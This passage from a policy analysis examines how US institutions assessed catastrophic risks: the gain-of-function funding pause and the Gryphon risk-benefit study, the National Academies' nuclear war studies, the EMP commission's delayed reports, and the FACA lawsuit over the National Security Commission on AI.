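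Collins and the health secretary accepted the advice. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence. Readers could then examine the science, the votes and much of the argument, but not the briefing, so they could not tell how much the briefing, rather than the revised papers, had changed members' minds.

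### The funding pause and the Gryphon study

The broader assessment began after mistakes at government laboratories in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a worker found forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened confidence that the best laboratories did not make basic errors. On 17 October the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten proceed.

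Officials asked the biosecurity board to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits of the research, and then to recommend a policy. They also asked the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, to hold public meetings. The first took place in December 2014. According to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), participants discussed laboratory safety, alternatives to the experiments, the fair distribution of risks around the world, and public trust. The microbiologist David Relman told them that people needed to say much more precisely which kinds of research worried them. The meetings produced no joint recommendations and, because they were open symposia, were not subject to the academies' rules for committees that write them.

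In March 2015 NIH gave Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy in Maryland, a $1.1 million contract for the risk-benefit study, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The work took eight months. Casagrande, who led the study, describes its three parts in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016).

- **Accidents.** Gryphon modelled events such as spills and equipment failures, the chance that each would infect someone, and the chance that an infection would grow into an outbreak. This part was fully quantitative.
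- **Deliberate misuse.** The team could not calculate how often someone would steal a virus or attack a laboratory, so this part was only partly quantitative. It considered, among other things, how frequent such acts would have to be to cause as many deaths as accidents.
- **Benefits.** Gryphon asked what the experiments contributed to vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance, and whether safer research could do the same. It described the answers in words.

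The study estimated how much the risk would change if a laboratory worked with a modified virus instead of an ordinary (wild-type) one. Gryphon found that human error causes most laboratory accidents, but that nobody had good figures on how often people in biology laboratories make mistakes. Comparing the two viruses avoids this gap if the accident rate is the same for both, because the rate cancels out when one risk is divided by the other.

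In an invented example, a laboratory infection with the ordinary virus has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people, and an infection with the modified virus has a 5% chance of starting a pandemic that kills two million. The modification makes the work ten times riskier, whatever the accident rate. With one infection every 100 years, the expected toll rises from 100 deaths a year to 1,000. With one every 10,000 years, it rises from one death a year to ten. Officials can use the ratio to decide which experiments need the closest review, but they cannot judge from it alone whether the risk is acceptable.

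The ratios varied widely by virus and by modification. Some changes, such as making a coronavirus more transmissible, could greatly increase the chance of a global outbreak, while others added little. Gryphon found that current vaccine production depended on strains altered to grow well, but that safer approaches could provide at least some of the benefits of many other experiments. The study did not give a firm estimate of how often gain-of-function research would cause a pandemic.

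### Was anything withheld?

The report was about 1,000 pages long, and almost all of the assessment's substance appears to be public. Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024) hosts the draft final report, its bibliographies, the slides, and supplements on narrow subjects such as how ducks breathe. No classified annex is publicly known. Like RAND's later assessment, the study relied largely on published science, along with interviews.

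However, an NSABB working group had access to the study before the public did. According to the board's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies*, the group saw the work plan in June 2015, received updates and some early products from July, and heard the results in November. The public got the draft in December, weeks before the full board debated it on 7 January 2016. Outsiders could still comment before the final recommendations that May, but by then the working group had been discussing the study for almost a year.

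### The dispute over the numbers

Critics and defenders of the research had already published risk estimates that differed by a factor of millions. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a health security centre in Baltimore, based their figures on past infections in high-security American laboratories. They estimated that each year of work on a highly transmissible new influenza strain in one such laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year of work.

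Fouchier replied that averages from other laboratories did not apply to his. His staff were vaccinated, handled the virus in sealed cabinets and had antiviral drugs available. He calculated that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range equals one pandemic in 1,000 to 10,000 years of work.

Fouchier was right that laboratories differ, but his figure has the weakness Ord and colleagues found in very small probabilities. If his argument had even a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the true risk in that case were Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, the possibility of error alone would add a risk of one in 10 million a year, about 3,300 times his figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was less precise but easier to defend, because it started from actual accidents. Its weak point was the death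 toll, for which they assumed that a strain adapted to ferrets might spread among people and remain highly lethal.

Gryphon's comparisons did not resolve this, and they raised a new difficulty because the result depends on which ordinary virus is used for comparison. At an academies meeting in February 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic influenza strain. That strain is so dangerous that almost any modified virus looks tolerable beside it. If a laboratory infection with it had a 20% chance of killing 20 million people, the modified virus in the example above would carry a fortieth of its risk, even though it is ten times riskier than the ordinary virus in that example. The comparison is fair if the laboratory would otherwise be working with the 1918 strain, but not if it would be doing something harmless.

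Critics also objected that the study, despite its title, could not weigh the risks against the benefits. It expressed the risks from accidents in numbers and the benefits in words, so one could not be subtracted from the other. To quantify the benefits, Gryphon would have had to guess how many lives an experiment might save by contributing to a vaccine that did not yet exist. Some scholars proposed pricing the risk instead, by requiring laboratories to buy liability insurance or having the state charge them for the expected harm. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk carefully, but no private insurer could cover claims for millions of deaths.

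NIH also commissioned an ethics paper from a philosopher. It reviewed the literature and suggested questions for the board, such as whether the people exposed to the risk would share in the benefits, and whether a safer experiment would be enough. It treated the acceptability of research as a matter of degree. The paper was a useful addition because a pandemic puts people all over the world at risk, and neither a favourable ratio of benefits to risks nor a national policy shows that they would consent.

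### From advice to policy

The academies held their second public meeting in March 2016 to discuss the Gryphon study and the board's draft policy (National Academies, *Gain-of-Function Research*, 2016). The board approved its final recommendations on 24 May. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight: work likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended that such proposals go through an additional multidisciplinary review before any agency funded them. The board also said that some studies should not be done at all because no benefit could justify the risk, but it did not list any.

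The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017. The health department adopted its own version on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, three years and two months after it began. Departments had to send proposals for creating, transferring or using enhanced "potential pandemic pathogens" to a special review group. Vaccine development and the collection of natural viruses did not count as creating enhanced pathogens.

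The health department's reviews were much less open than the consultation that led to them. The reviewers were federal officials, and the department did not publish their names or reasoning. In 2019 journalists revealed that the group had approved projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested that the public could not judge decisions it did not know about. By early 2022 the group had reviewed only three projects. Outsiders could not tell whether very few projects met the definition or funding officials were referring too few of the projects that did.

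### The funder's role

NIH had a stake in the outcome. It had funded the bird flu experiments, it paid for the study of their risks, and its staff ran the board that judged the study. If the assessment had condemned the research, it would have reflected badly on NIH's past decisions. Hiring an outside company, Gryphon, gave the study some independence, but Gryphon followed a framework that the board had approved and reported to the board's working group during the study.

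Many of the experts also had a professional interest. A microbiologist who owns no shares may still depend on NIH grants, or have colleagues whose laboratories would lose money under stricter rules. Fouchier himself sat on the panel that discussed Gryphon's results in January 2016. The board requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, as NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show it doing at the start of a meeting, and its charter lets members with a conflict step aside from a vote. These rules work well when a member's own grant is under discussion, but less well when an entire field shares a loyalty.

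The usual reply is that few other people had the knowledge. Someone who has never worked with influenza would struggle to judge whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, or whether a result in ferrets applies to people. The organisers also heard from critics, including Inglesby, who sat on the same panel as Fouchier. This is a good argument for questioning virologists closely about the science but, as with the collider physicists, it does not extend to how much risk the public should accept. The board also had members from ethics, law and national security, but NIH staff controlled its agenda.

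### The 2024 rules and the 2025 order

Covid-19 made the subject far more political. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. In January 2023 the board recommended wider oversight, including an end to the blanket exemptions for vaccine work and surveillance. In May 2024 the government issued a policy that merged the existing systems and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

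President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the 2024 rules were due to start. The order required agencies to suspend funding for potentially "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within about four months. The deadline passed without one, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complained in September. Meanwhile, NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is an odd target for a policy prompted by fear of pandemics.

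The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if they could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Research that merely could lead to one of the outcomes may go ahead after a review to make sure it will not fall under the ban. The policy gives no figure for "substantial risk", so two panels could reasonably classify the same experiment differently.

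NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the first explicit prohibition on such research in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Some supporters of tighter control were less happy. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice, while Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) feared that the policy would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

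A single "independent third-party review body" will examine borderline proposals. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set it up. The body is more open than the 2017 group and must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report its recommendations every year. But the agencies that fund the research create the body, and its members include government officials as well as outside specialists. Its public reports must leave out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory security or business secrets. The 2025 suspensions continue until the body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The last deadline for that guidance is 16 January 2027.

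Scientists still judge their own work first, because each applicant must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy. The new body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a researcher or university can lose federal life-science funding for five years over a false "no". Universities must also report dangerous research funded by others, but agencies will treat those reports as business information where appropriate, so the public may never see them. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop all privately funded work.

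### What became of the board

The policy does not mention the biosecurity board, which still exists in some form. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, lists 75 health department committees that the Trump administration ended in 2025, and the board is not among them. An NIH notice of March 2026 still listed it as one of the agency's committees. Congress requires the board to exist, but its charter, filed in April 2024, was due to expire after two years unless renewed. In September 2026 NIH still displayed that charter, and listed five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since 21 November 2024.

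The board's last assignment was to study how AI models and other software could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and how to reduce that risk without losing the benefits. The assignment referred to the 2024 rules, which the government has since replaced. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research from its funding ban unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. It also assigns a group of federal agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology.

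## The US National Academies' studies of nuclear war

Congress has asked the National Academies for full studies of nuclear war that draw partly on secret evidence, whereas in the gain-of-function debate the Academies hosted public meetings but made no recommendations. Congress founded the first academy in 1863 as a private institution to advise the country on science, and its members elect their successors. The Academies have studied nuclear war for decades. The Arms Control Association points to a 640-page volume from 1986 on the medical consequences of nuclear war.

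Congress has good reason to look outside the executive branch for assessments of nuclear war. The Defense Department plans for nuclear war, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the warheads. If either agency assessed the danger alone, it would be judging its own work. An Academies committee can read some of the agencies' classified information but doesn't answer to either agency.

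### Rules for the committees

The Academies' committees are exempt from the ordinary law on advisory committees, but since 1997 they have had rules of their own. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) chapter, an agency may not use a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must also:

- publish the names and short biographies of proposed members and let the public comment, before the appointments if practicable;
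- make members disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and try to appoint nobody who has one unless the conflict is unavoidable and public;
- try to balance the membership;
- open the meetings at which a committee gathers information from outsiders;
- publish a brief summary of each private meeting, with who attended and what they discussed;
- publish the final report, and then the names of the outside reviewers who read the draft.

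The Academies may withhold anything exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, including classified information. If a report contains such material, they must publish an abbreviated version, which gives the public more than the usual one-sentence mention of a classified annex. But the Academies themselves decide whether a panel is balanced and whether a conflict of interest is unavoidable. Reviewers' comments stay confidential, and reviewers don't endorse the conclusions or see the final draft.

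### Estimating the risk of nuclear war

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019), which contains the text both chambers agreed on, required the Secretary of Defense to commission the first study. The study had to examine whether risk assessment methods could be applied to nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and how assumptions in nuclear policy affect national security. The Secretary had to send it to Congress within a year, "without change". It had to be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

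The Academies divided the work into two phases. In the first, the committee used only public information to identify the risks, review earlier research and compare methods. In the second, it received classified briefings and examined the assumptions behind American strategy. Neither phase included an estimate of the risk.

The public volume from the first phase, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), explains why such an estimate is difficult. There is little direct evidence, and even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer limited information about a war with modern weapons. The committee identified seven types of routes to war, including escalation, accidents, unauthorised launches and decisions based on false information. These can overlap, since an accident could create a false warning. The likelihood of each depends on what leaders believe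 and intend, and on how they respond to one another.

For some of these risks, experts' judgement is often the only information available. The committee was unsure how useful an overall estimate would be to policymakers, and it did not try to narrow the very wide range of estimates that RAND later quoted. It saw more value in analysing smaller questions, such as which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit most often, or how likely a border detector is to pick up a given amount of radiation.

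### What the classified phase found

The committee then spent seven months in classified meetings, including sessions at the Pentagon and at Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Its full report contained controlled unclassified information, so the Academies published an abbreviated version in 2023. They restored some of the missing text in an expanded version, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024).

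The committee found that officials analysed many narrow nuclear questions but rarely the overall risk of war. Strategic Command was an exception. It assessed the risk that deterrence would fail with each nuclear-armed adversary, updated its assessments daily and sent the defence secretary a weekly summary. Officials briefed the president directly on these assessments at least twice early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

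These assessments were qualitative and left out accidental launches, minor conflicts and emerging technologies such as AI. A judgement that reached the president therefore omitted accidents, which the committee lists among its seven routes to war. Other agencies either did not know about the work or dismissed it. The committee recommended sharing it more widely within the government, and suggested that outside experts could review the general method without seeing the sensitive details.

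The National Academies also found that the Defense Department's models of the harm from nuclear weapons concentrated on immediate military effects, mainly blast and some fallout, and left out nuclear winter and social and political collapse. The modellers said that nobody had asked them to add the missing effects, except for electromagnetic ones. Commanders must estimate the harm to civilians before using conventional weapons, but the Academies' committee heard that the equivalent requirement for nuclear weapons was narrower.

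Readers without a security clearance can't check much of this. The National Academies cite briefings by speaker and date, and people who did not attend can't look them up. Readers also can't tell whether Strategic Command's assessments are any good, and the committee recorded which methods agencies used without evaluating how well they used them.

The committee also could not see anything classified above Secret, and it did not receive the classified versions of the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy or the Nuclear Posture Review. This was a serious gap, because Congress had asked it to examine the assumptions underlying the strategy in those documents. The Academies disclosed the gap in a footnote, so readers can at least discount the conclusions accordingly.

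The reason for withholding the remaining text is unclear. The title of the public version describes the full report as controlled but unclassified, but the National Academies call it "the classified report" in their catalogue. This matters to anyone who wants the rest released, because different rules protect the two kinds of information.

### The environmental effects

The second study dealt with the consequences of a nuclear war rather than its likelihood. The U.S. Congress' *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) required the NNSA to commission it and set a deadline of mid-2022. The law again called for an unclassified report with an optional classified annex. It also required the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to give the Academies the information they needed, including war scenarios.

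The National Academies released *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025, about three years late. The study again had two phases. Only members with clearances took part in the classified phase, which evaluated how models estimate the smoke and dust that nuclear explosions would put into the atmosphere. The terms of the study called for a classified interim report and an unclassified summary, without details of specific scenarios, that the public report could draw on.

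The committee had 15 members, including climate scientists, ecologists and a specialist in public health. Some worked for institutions with ties to the sponsor. Katherine Lundquist came from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and co-chair Meng-Dawn Cheng from Oak Ridge, another Energy Department laboratory. Some also had an intellectual stake. Lundquist had co-written a Livermore study of the climate effects of a regional war, and Nicole Lovenduski had published on ozone loss with Brian Toon and Alan Robock, two leading researchers on nuclear winter. As with gain-of-function research, few people without such connections could have judged the science.

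### Who supplied the scenarios

The National Academies based the four public scenarios on publicly available estimates of nuclear stockpiles. The committee generally assumed that countries would use about half their available weapons, mostly against military targets. It did not assign a probability to any scenario. The combined yields below are the sums of its figures for each size of weapon.

| Scenario | Explosions | In or near cities | Combined yield |
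|---|---|---|---|
| Large, based on the United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 815 megatons |
| Moderate, based on the United States and China | 400 | 180 | 154 megatons |
| Regional, based on India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 3 megatons |
| A single demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0.02 megatons |

The largest scenario has about an eighth of the explosive power that the Academies used as a baseline in 1985, when arsenals were far bigger. Because the inputs are public, readers can spot loose assumptions. The committee says it based the moderate scenario on half of China's 500 weapons and an equal American response, which would make 500 explosions, but the scenario has 400. The discrepancy matters little, since the committee warns that the true numbers could be more than double or less than half of its own.

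These are not official war plans. Readers cannot compare them with anything the Defense Department supplied about real scenarios, because that material belonged to the classified phase.

### Soot, climate and food

The committee reviewed existing research on each step from the explosions to the food supply. It ran no models and did not estimate how much the world would cool, or how many people would starve, in any of its four war scenarios.

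Rain and settling remove smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, so nuclear winter depends on soot reaching the stratosphere, where it can last for years. Soot there would also damage the ozone layer. Rainfall would change within about two weeks, while the oceans could stay disturbed for decades after the smoke had cleared. In the worst cases, the light available for photosynthesis in the sea would fall by up to half. Cooling and changes in rainfall would reduce crop yields and livestock production far from the fighting, and global trade could spread the shortages or help relieve them.

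Estimates of the soot from a nuclear war differ greatly. The National Academies describe work from 2007 in which Toon, Robock and their colleagues considered a war where 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each hit crowded cities. In their model, 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by an average of 1.25°C and cut rainfall by about 10%. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from a similar war using the fuel in a generic American suburb. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and the change in temperature was statistically insignificant.

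When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot into its own climate model, however, temperatures fell by as much as 2°C. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the fires. Other scientists can investigate that disagreement without a security clearance, because it depends on what cities contain, how they burn and how smoke rises.

The choice of targets also affects how much soot a war would produce. The committee's regional scenario has 20 explosions in or near cities, compared with 100 in the 2007 work. If each urban explosion produced the same amount of soot, this change alone would cut the soot from cities by four-fifths. But outsiders cannot find out whether military planners would spare cities to that extent.

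The committee lists many other uncertainties. Researchers know little about the fuel in modern cities, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, or how much soot rain would wash out. Predictions for the oceans rely on a single model, and few studies cover the effect of sudden cooling on crops and ecosystems. These uncertainties accumulate at each step, so estimates of hunger are less certain than estimates of soot.

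The committee mainly proposed that several research teams run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists already do. It also asked the NNSA to convene experts to write a fuller set of scenarios. This would give the NNSA, which maintains US nuclear weapons, considerable influence over which wars the scientists study. At the launch, committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*. That advice suits a study of the most plausible wars, but an assessment of global catastrophic risk must also cover extreme cases.

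### The electromagnetic pulse commission

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a vast area. Congress set up a commission on this threat in the defence act for 2001 and extended it in the act for 2016. Unlike the Academies, the commission had to wait for the Defense Department to clear its texts, even those it wrote as unclassified.

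The commission finished gathering information in June 2017 and dated its executive report July 2017. The department cleared that report for publication on 9 April 2018, according to the EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2018). In *More New EMP Commission Reports Released* (2018), Secure the Grid says the first three reports were released on 8 May and complains that the next three spent 11 months at the department. The last three appeared in January 2019 but carried a clearance date of July 2018, which Secure the Grid calls "disingenuous" in *Final Three Unclassified EMP Commission Reports Released* (2019).

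High Frontier, which shares the commission's view of the threat, also accuses the department of delaying the commission's start and its work. Both groups campaign on the issue, and the dates show that the release was slow but not why. Whatever the motive, the delay meant that the public could read the reports only after the commission had closed and could no longer defend or correct them. Its chairman and chief of staff were already protesting the closure in October 2017.

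The commission found one good way around secrecy. According to its chief of staff, Peter Vincent Pry, it used openly available measurements from two Soviet nuclear tests in 1962 to calculate a peak strength of 85 volts per kilometre for part of the pulse. Other engineers could check this figure without access to American weapons data. Yet Pry also argued that new studies by the electricity industry were unnecessary because the Defense Department already had accurate data, which it should share. Until the department shared its data, industry studies were one of the few independent checks on the commission's claims.

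The Academies had similar trouble with a report on the vulnerability of the electricity grid, which they completed in 2007 for public release. *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (Aftergood 2012) recounts that Homeland Security classified the whole report over the authors' objections. Most of it came out only in November 2012. The duty to publish an abbreviated version is of little use if an agency classifies the whole text.

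### Are cleared outsiders a sufficient check?

Supporters of relying on outside experts with security clearances can cite the risk study. After its classified briefings, the committee reviewed the public conclusions from its first phase and found that none needed changing. This gives readers some assurance that the classified evidence the committee saw did not contradict the public volume. The committee also criticised its sponsor publicly, reporting that the Defense Department's models ignored much of the harm from nuclear weapons. The independent experts could do this without publishing anything that would help an enemy, and the law barred the Secretary from changing their text before it reached Congress.

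Secrecy may also hide less than people suppose. Frankel and his co-authors reviewed the physical consequences of nuclear war and judged that no one could fully assess them. If they are right, classified files don't establish how bad a nuclear winter would be, and open research on fires and crops will do more to settle the question than declassification.

The committee's assurance is limited because it could not vouch for strategy documents it had not seen and did not test the assessments it was shown. The assurance is also hard to challenge. When physicists published their arguments about colliders, other physicists found the mistakes, but nobody outside a classified meeting can correct misunderstandings that arise there.

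The pool of experts is also small. Henry Willis, who led RAND's assessment for Homeland Security, sat on the committee for the classified phase. Five of the seven reviewers the National Academies name worked for military universities, weapons laboratories or MITRE, a research organisation that does much work for the government. George Apostolakis had briefed the committee in the first phase and later helped oversee the review. These people are well qualified but likely to share assumptions about deterrence that a historian, a peace researcher or a scientist from a country without nuclear weapons might question.

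Outsiders can check estimates of the consequences of nuclear war more fully than estimates of its likelihood. They can test the consequences by running their own models on the public scenarios, whatever the real war plans contain. For likelihood, the public volumes let them examine the methods and notice omissions such as accidental launches, but not test the intelligence or the official judgements based on it. Only outside experts with security clearances can do that, and they need access to the main strategy documents and permission to evaluate the quality of the work.

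A panel with security clearances could also make studies of nuclear war's consequences easier to trust. Without disclosing any targets, it could say publicly whether the unclassified scenarios cover the range of wars that officials plan for, including the share of explosions in cities.

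## The US National Security Commission on AI and the law on advisory committees

The National Academies have their own rules for advising the American government, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) covers most other panels of outsiders. Agencies reported 1,021 such panels for the 2023 fiscal year, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president from 2018 to 2021, worked in private for its first year and lost a court case in which it argued that the act did not apply to it.

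### How the act works

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies to a group that Congress, the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice for the executive branch, if at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. The group's name makes no difference, so a "task force" or "working group" can count. The act governs a committee from its creation to its last meeting.

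1. Before the first meeting, officials file a charter with the relevant committees of Congress. It sets out the committee's task, the official it will advise, its expected cost and how often it will meet. A committee lapses after two years unless officials renew it or a statute gives it a different life.
2. Whoever creates the committee must make it "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do.
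3. The agency announces each meeting in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The minimum notice used to be 15 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), which took its present form that December, cuts it to seven.
4. Anyone may attend and submit a written statement, though the agency decides whether visitors may speak. A federal official must be present throughout and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest. NIH's hold over the biosecurity board was therefore normal for an advisory committee.
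5. The committee must keep minutes and open its drafts and working papers to the public. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), by contrast, an agency generally waits for someone to ask. The exemptions in FOIA, such as the one for classified material, still apply.

An agency head can close all or part of a meeting on any of ten grounds in a separate law, the Government in the Sunshine Act, such as protecting state secrets, trade secrets or personal privacy. The agency head must give the reasons in writing, and the committee must still keep detailed minutes and report on its activities at least once a year. Outsiders therefore know that a closed session took place and why they could not attend. However, Stuessy and Marchsteiner cite a 2020 audit which found that some committees had broken the rules on minutes.

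The balance requirement is much vaguer. The regulations direct agencies to consider whom the advice might affect and to search widely for members, but they set no quotas, and the act sets no limit on the number of company executives. Congress is supposed to settle the balance itself when it drafts a law creating a committee.

### Experts and representatives

Members' ethics duties depend on the capacity in which they serve. Those chosen for their personal expertise usually become "special government employees", temporary officials who work no more than 130 days a year. They must use their own best judgement on the government's behalf. They file a financial disclosure with the agency and may have to sell an investment or stay out of a discussion, but they can generally keep their outside jobs and income.

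A representative speaks for a group, such as an industry or a trade union. Representatives are not government employees, so the conflict-of-interest laws do not cover them. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that agencies do not review representatives' finances either. The reasoning is that everyone expects a representative to be biased.

The same chief executive could serve as an expert or as a representative of AI developers. She would have to disclose her shares to the agency only if she served as an expert, though readers would know whose case she was making if she served as a representative. Problems arise when an agency calls someone a representative mainly to avoid the paperwork, or when the public assumes that an expert with large investments is neutral.

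### What the act leaves out

Officials can get a great deal of outside advice without complying with FACA. The main exemptions cover:

- committees that Congress exempts by name;
- committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, and those advising the Director of National Intelligence if the director decides that secrecy makes compliance impossible;
- committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees;
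- bodies that the executive branch does not actually manage or control, such as a trade association that writes its own safety standards;
- meetings at which people give individual advice or exchange facts;
- subcommittees that report only to a parent committee, provided that the parent deliberates on their work before adopting it.

The exemption for individual advice is probably the most useful one to officials dealing with AI companies. A cabinet secretary may invite ten chief executives to a meeting and ask each how dangerous the next models will be. The public has no right to attend or to see a record. If the ten start meeting regularly and agree on joint recommendations, the act may apply. This gives officials a reason not to ask experts for a common view, even though one that included any dissents would often be more useful to them than separate opinions.

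Subcommittees create a similar gap, because a small group can read the evidence and draft the conclusions in private, leaving the full committee to debate a nearly finished text in public. An agency can also pay a research institute for a report without forming a committee, as the Department of Homeland Security did with RAND.

### A commission to advance AI

Congress created the AI commission in August 2018, in its annual defence act. The armed services committee that proposed it wanted a bipartisan effort "focused on solving national security issues", as the chairman of one of its subcommittees later said at a House of Representatives hearing. The law required the commission to consider how the United States could "advance the development" of AI to meet its security needs. The commission also had to consider ethics, but Congress did not ask it whether the country should develop AI more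 slowly.

Congressional leaders chose 12 of the 15 members, with the chair and the senior opposition member of six committees each choosing one. The defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. Because 14 people made the choices separately, nobody was responsible for the overall balance of the commission's membership.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was his deputy. The other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft's research laboratories; and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google's cloud business. All four companies sold computing services to the government or hoped to. Other members came from universities and research institutes, including Jason Matheny, who later led RAND and advised on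 its catastrophic-risk assessment. No member came from a group that campaigns on privacy or civil liberties, although one, Mignon Clyburn, was a fellow of the Open Society Foundations.

Appointing executives was easy to justify, since companies were already doing the most advanced AI work in 2018 and officials needed to hear from the people doing it. But the executives also stood to gain if the government bought more AI, and the commission's job was to advise on how it should do so.

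### The lawsuit

The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, each time in private and without notice in the *Federal Register*. By September 2019 it had received more than 100 briefings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings, got neither, and sued the commission, Schmidt and the Defense Department on 27 September.

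The government first argued before Trevor McFadden, a federal district judge in Washington, that FOIA did not cover the commission because it was not an "agency". McFadden (2019) rejected this argument on 3 December in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He reasoned that FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and that Congress had described the commission in almost the same words. An appeals court had reached the same result in 1990 for a nuclear safety board whose statute had similar wording.

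The government replied that courts also ask whether a body has substantial independent authority, and that the commission had none. McFadden answered that courts use that test for units inside the White House, where disclosure might interfere with the president's own work, and that the commission was not in the White House. He also pointed out that Congress had created another panel, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, in the same defence act and had expressly exempted it from FOIA, but had not exempted the AI commission.

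The government then used its defeat on the first question to argue the second. It said that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. McFadden answered this argument in four main steps on 1 June 2020, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

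1. The commission fitted the definition. A statute had established it, and its job was to give the president findings and recommendations. Congress had again exempted the Solarium commission but not this one, and it had passed up a second chance when it extended the AI commission's life in 2019.
2. The older cases separating agencies from advisory committees concerned agencies in a narrower sense, meaning bodies with real power, such as the power to make binding decisions. The commission could only investigate and recommend. Congress had widened FOIA's definition of an agency in 1974, and that wider definition could include an advisory body.
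3. The commissioners were not "permanent part-time" employees, which would have taken the commission outside the act. Congress had called it a temporary organisation, and its members had day jobs and met irregularly. If a short government appointment were enough to escape FACA, the judge noted, the act would be easy to avoid.
4. The two laws did not conflict. The commission could answer requests for old records under FOIA and open its new meetings and papers under FACA. If FOIA let it withhold a document, FACA did too.

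McFadden ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. His order was a writ of mandamus, which compels officials to carry out a clear legal duty. EPIC needed the writ because it did not claim that FACA itself gave it a right to sue. A writ would be harder to get for the requirement that a committee be "fairly balanced", because meeting that requirement involves much more judgement than opening a meeting.

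The commission had begun releasing papers in January 2020, starting with 105 pages, and made 14 releases by the end of February 2021. One internal report condemned China's use of AI as "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. EPIC and the government settled the rest of the case in July 2021, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported.

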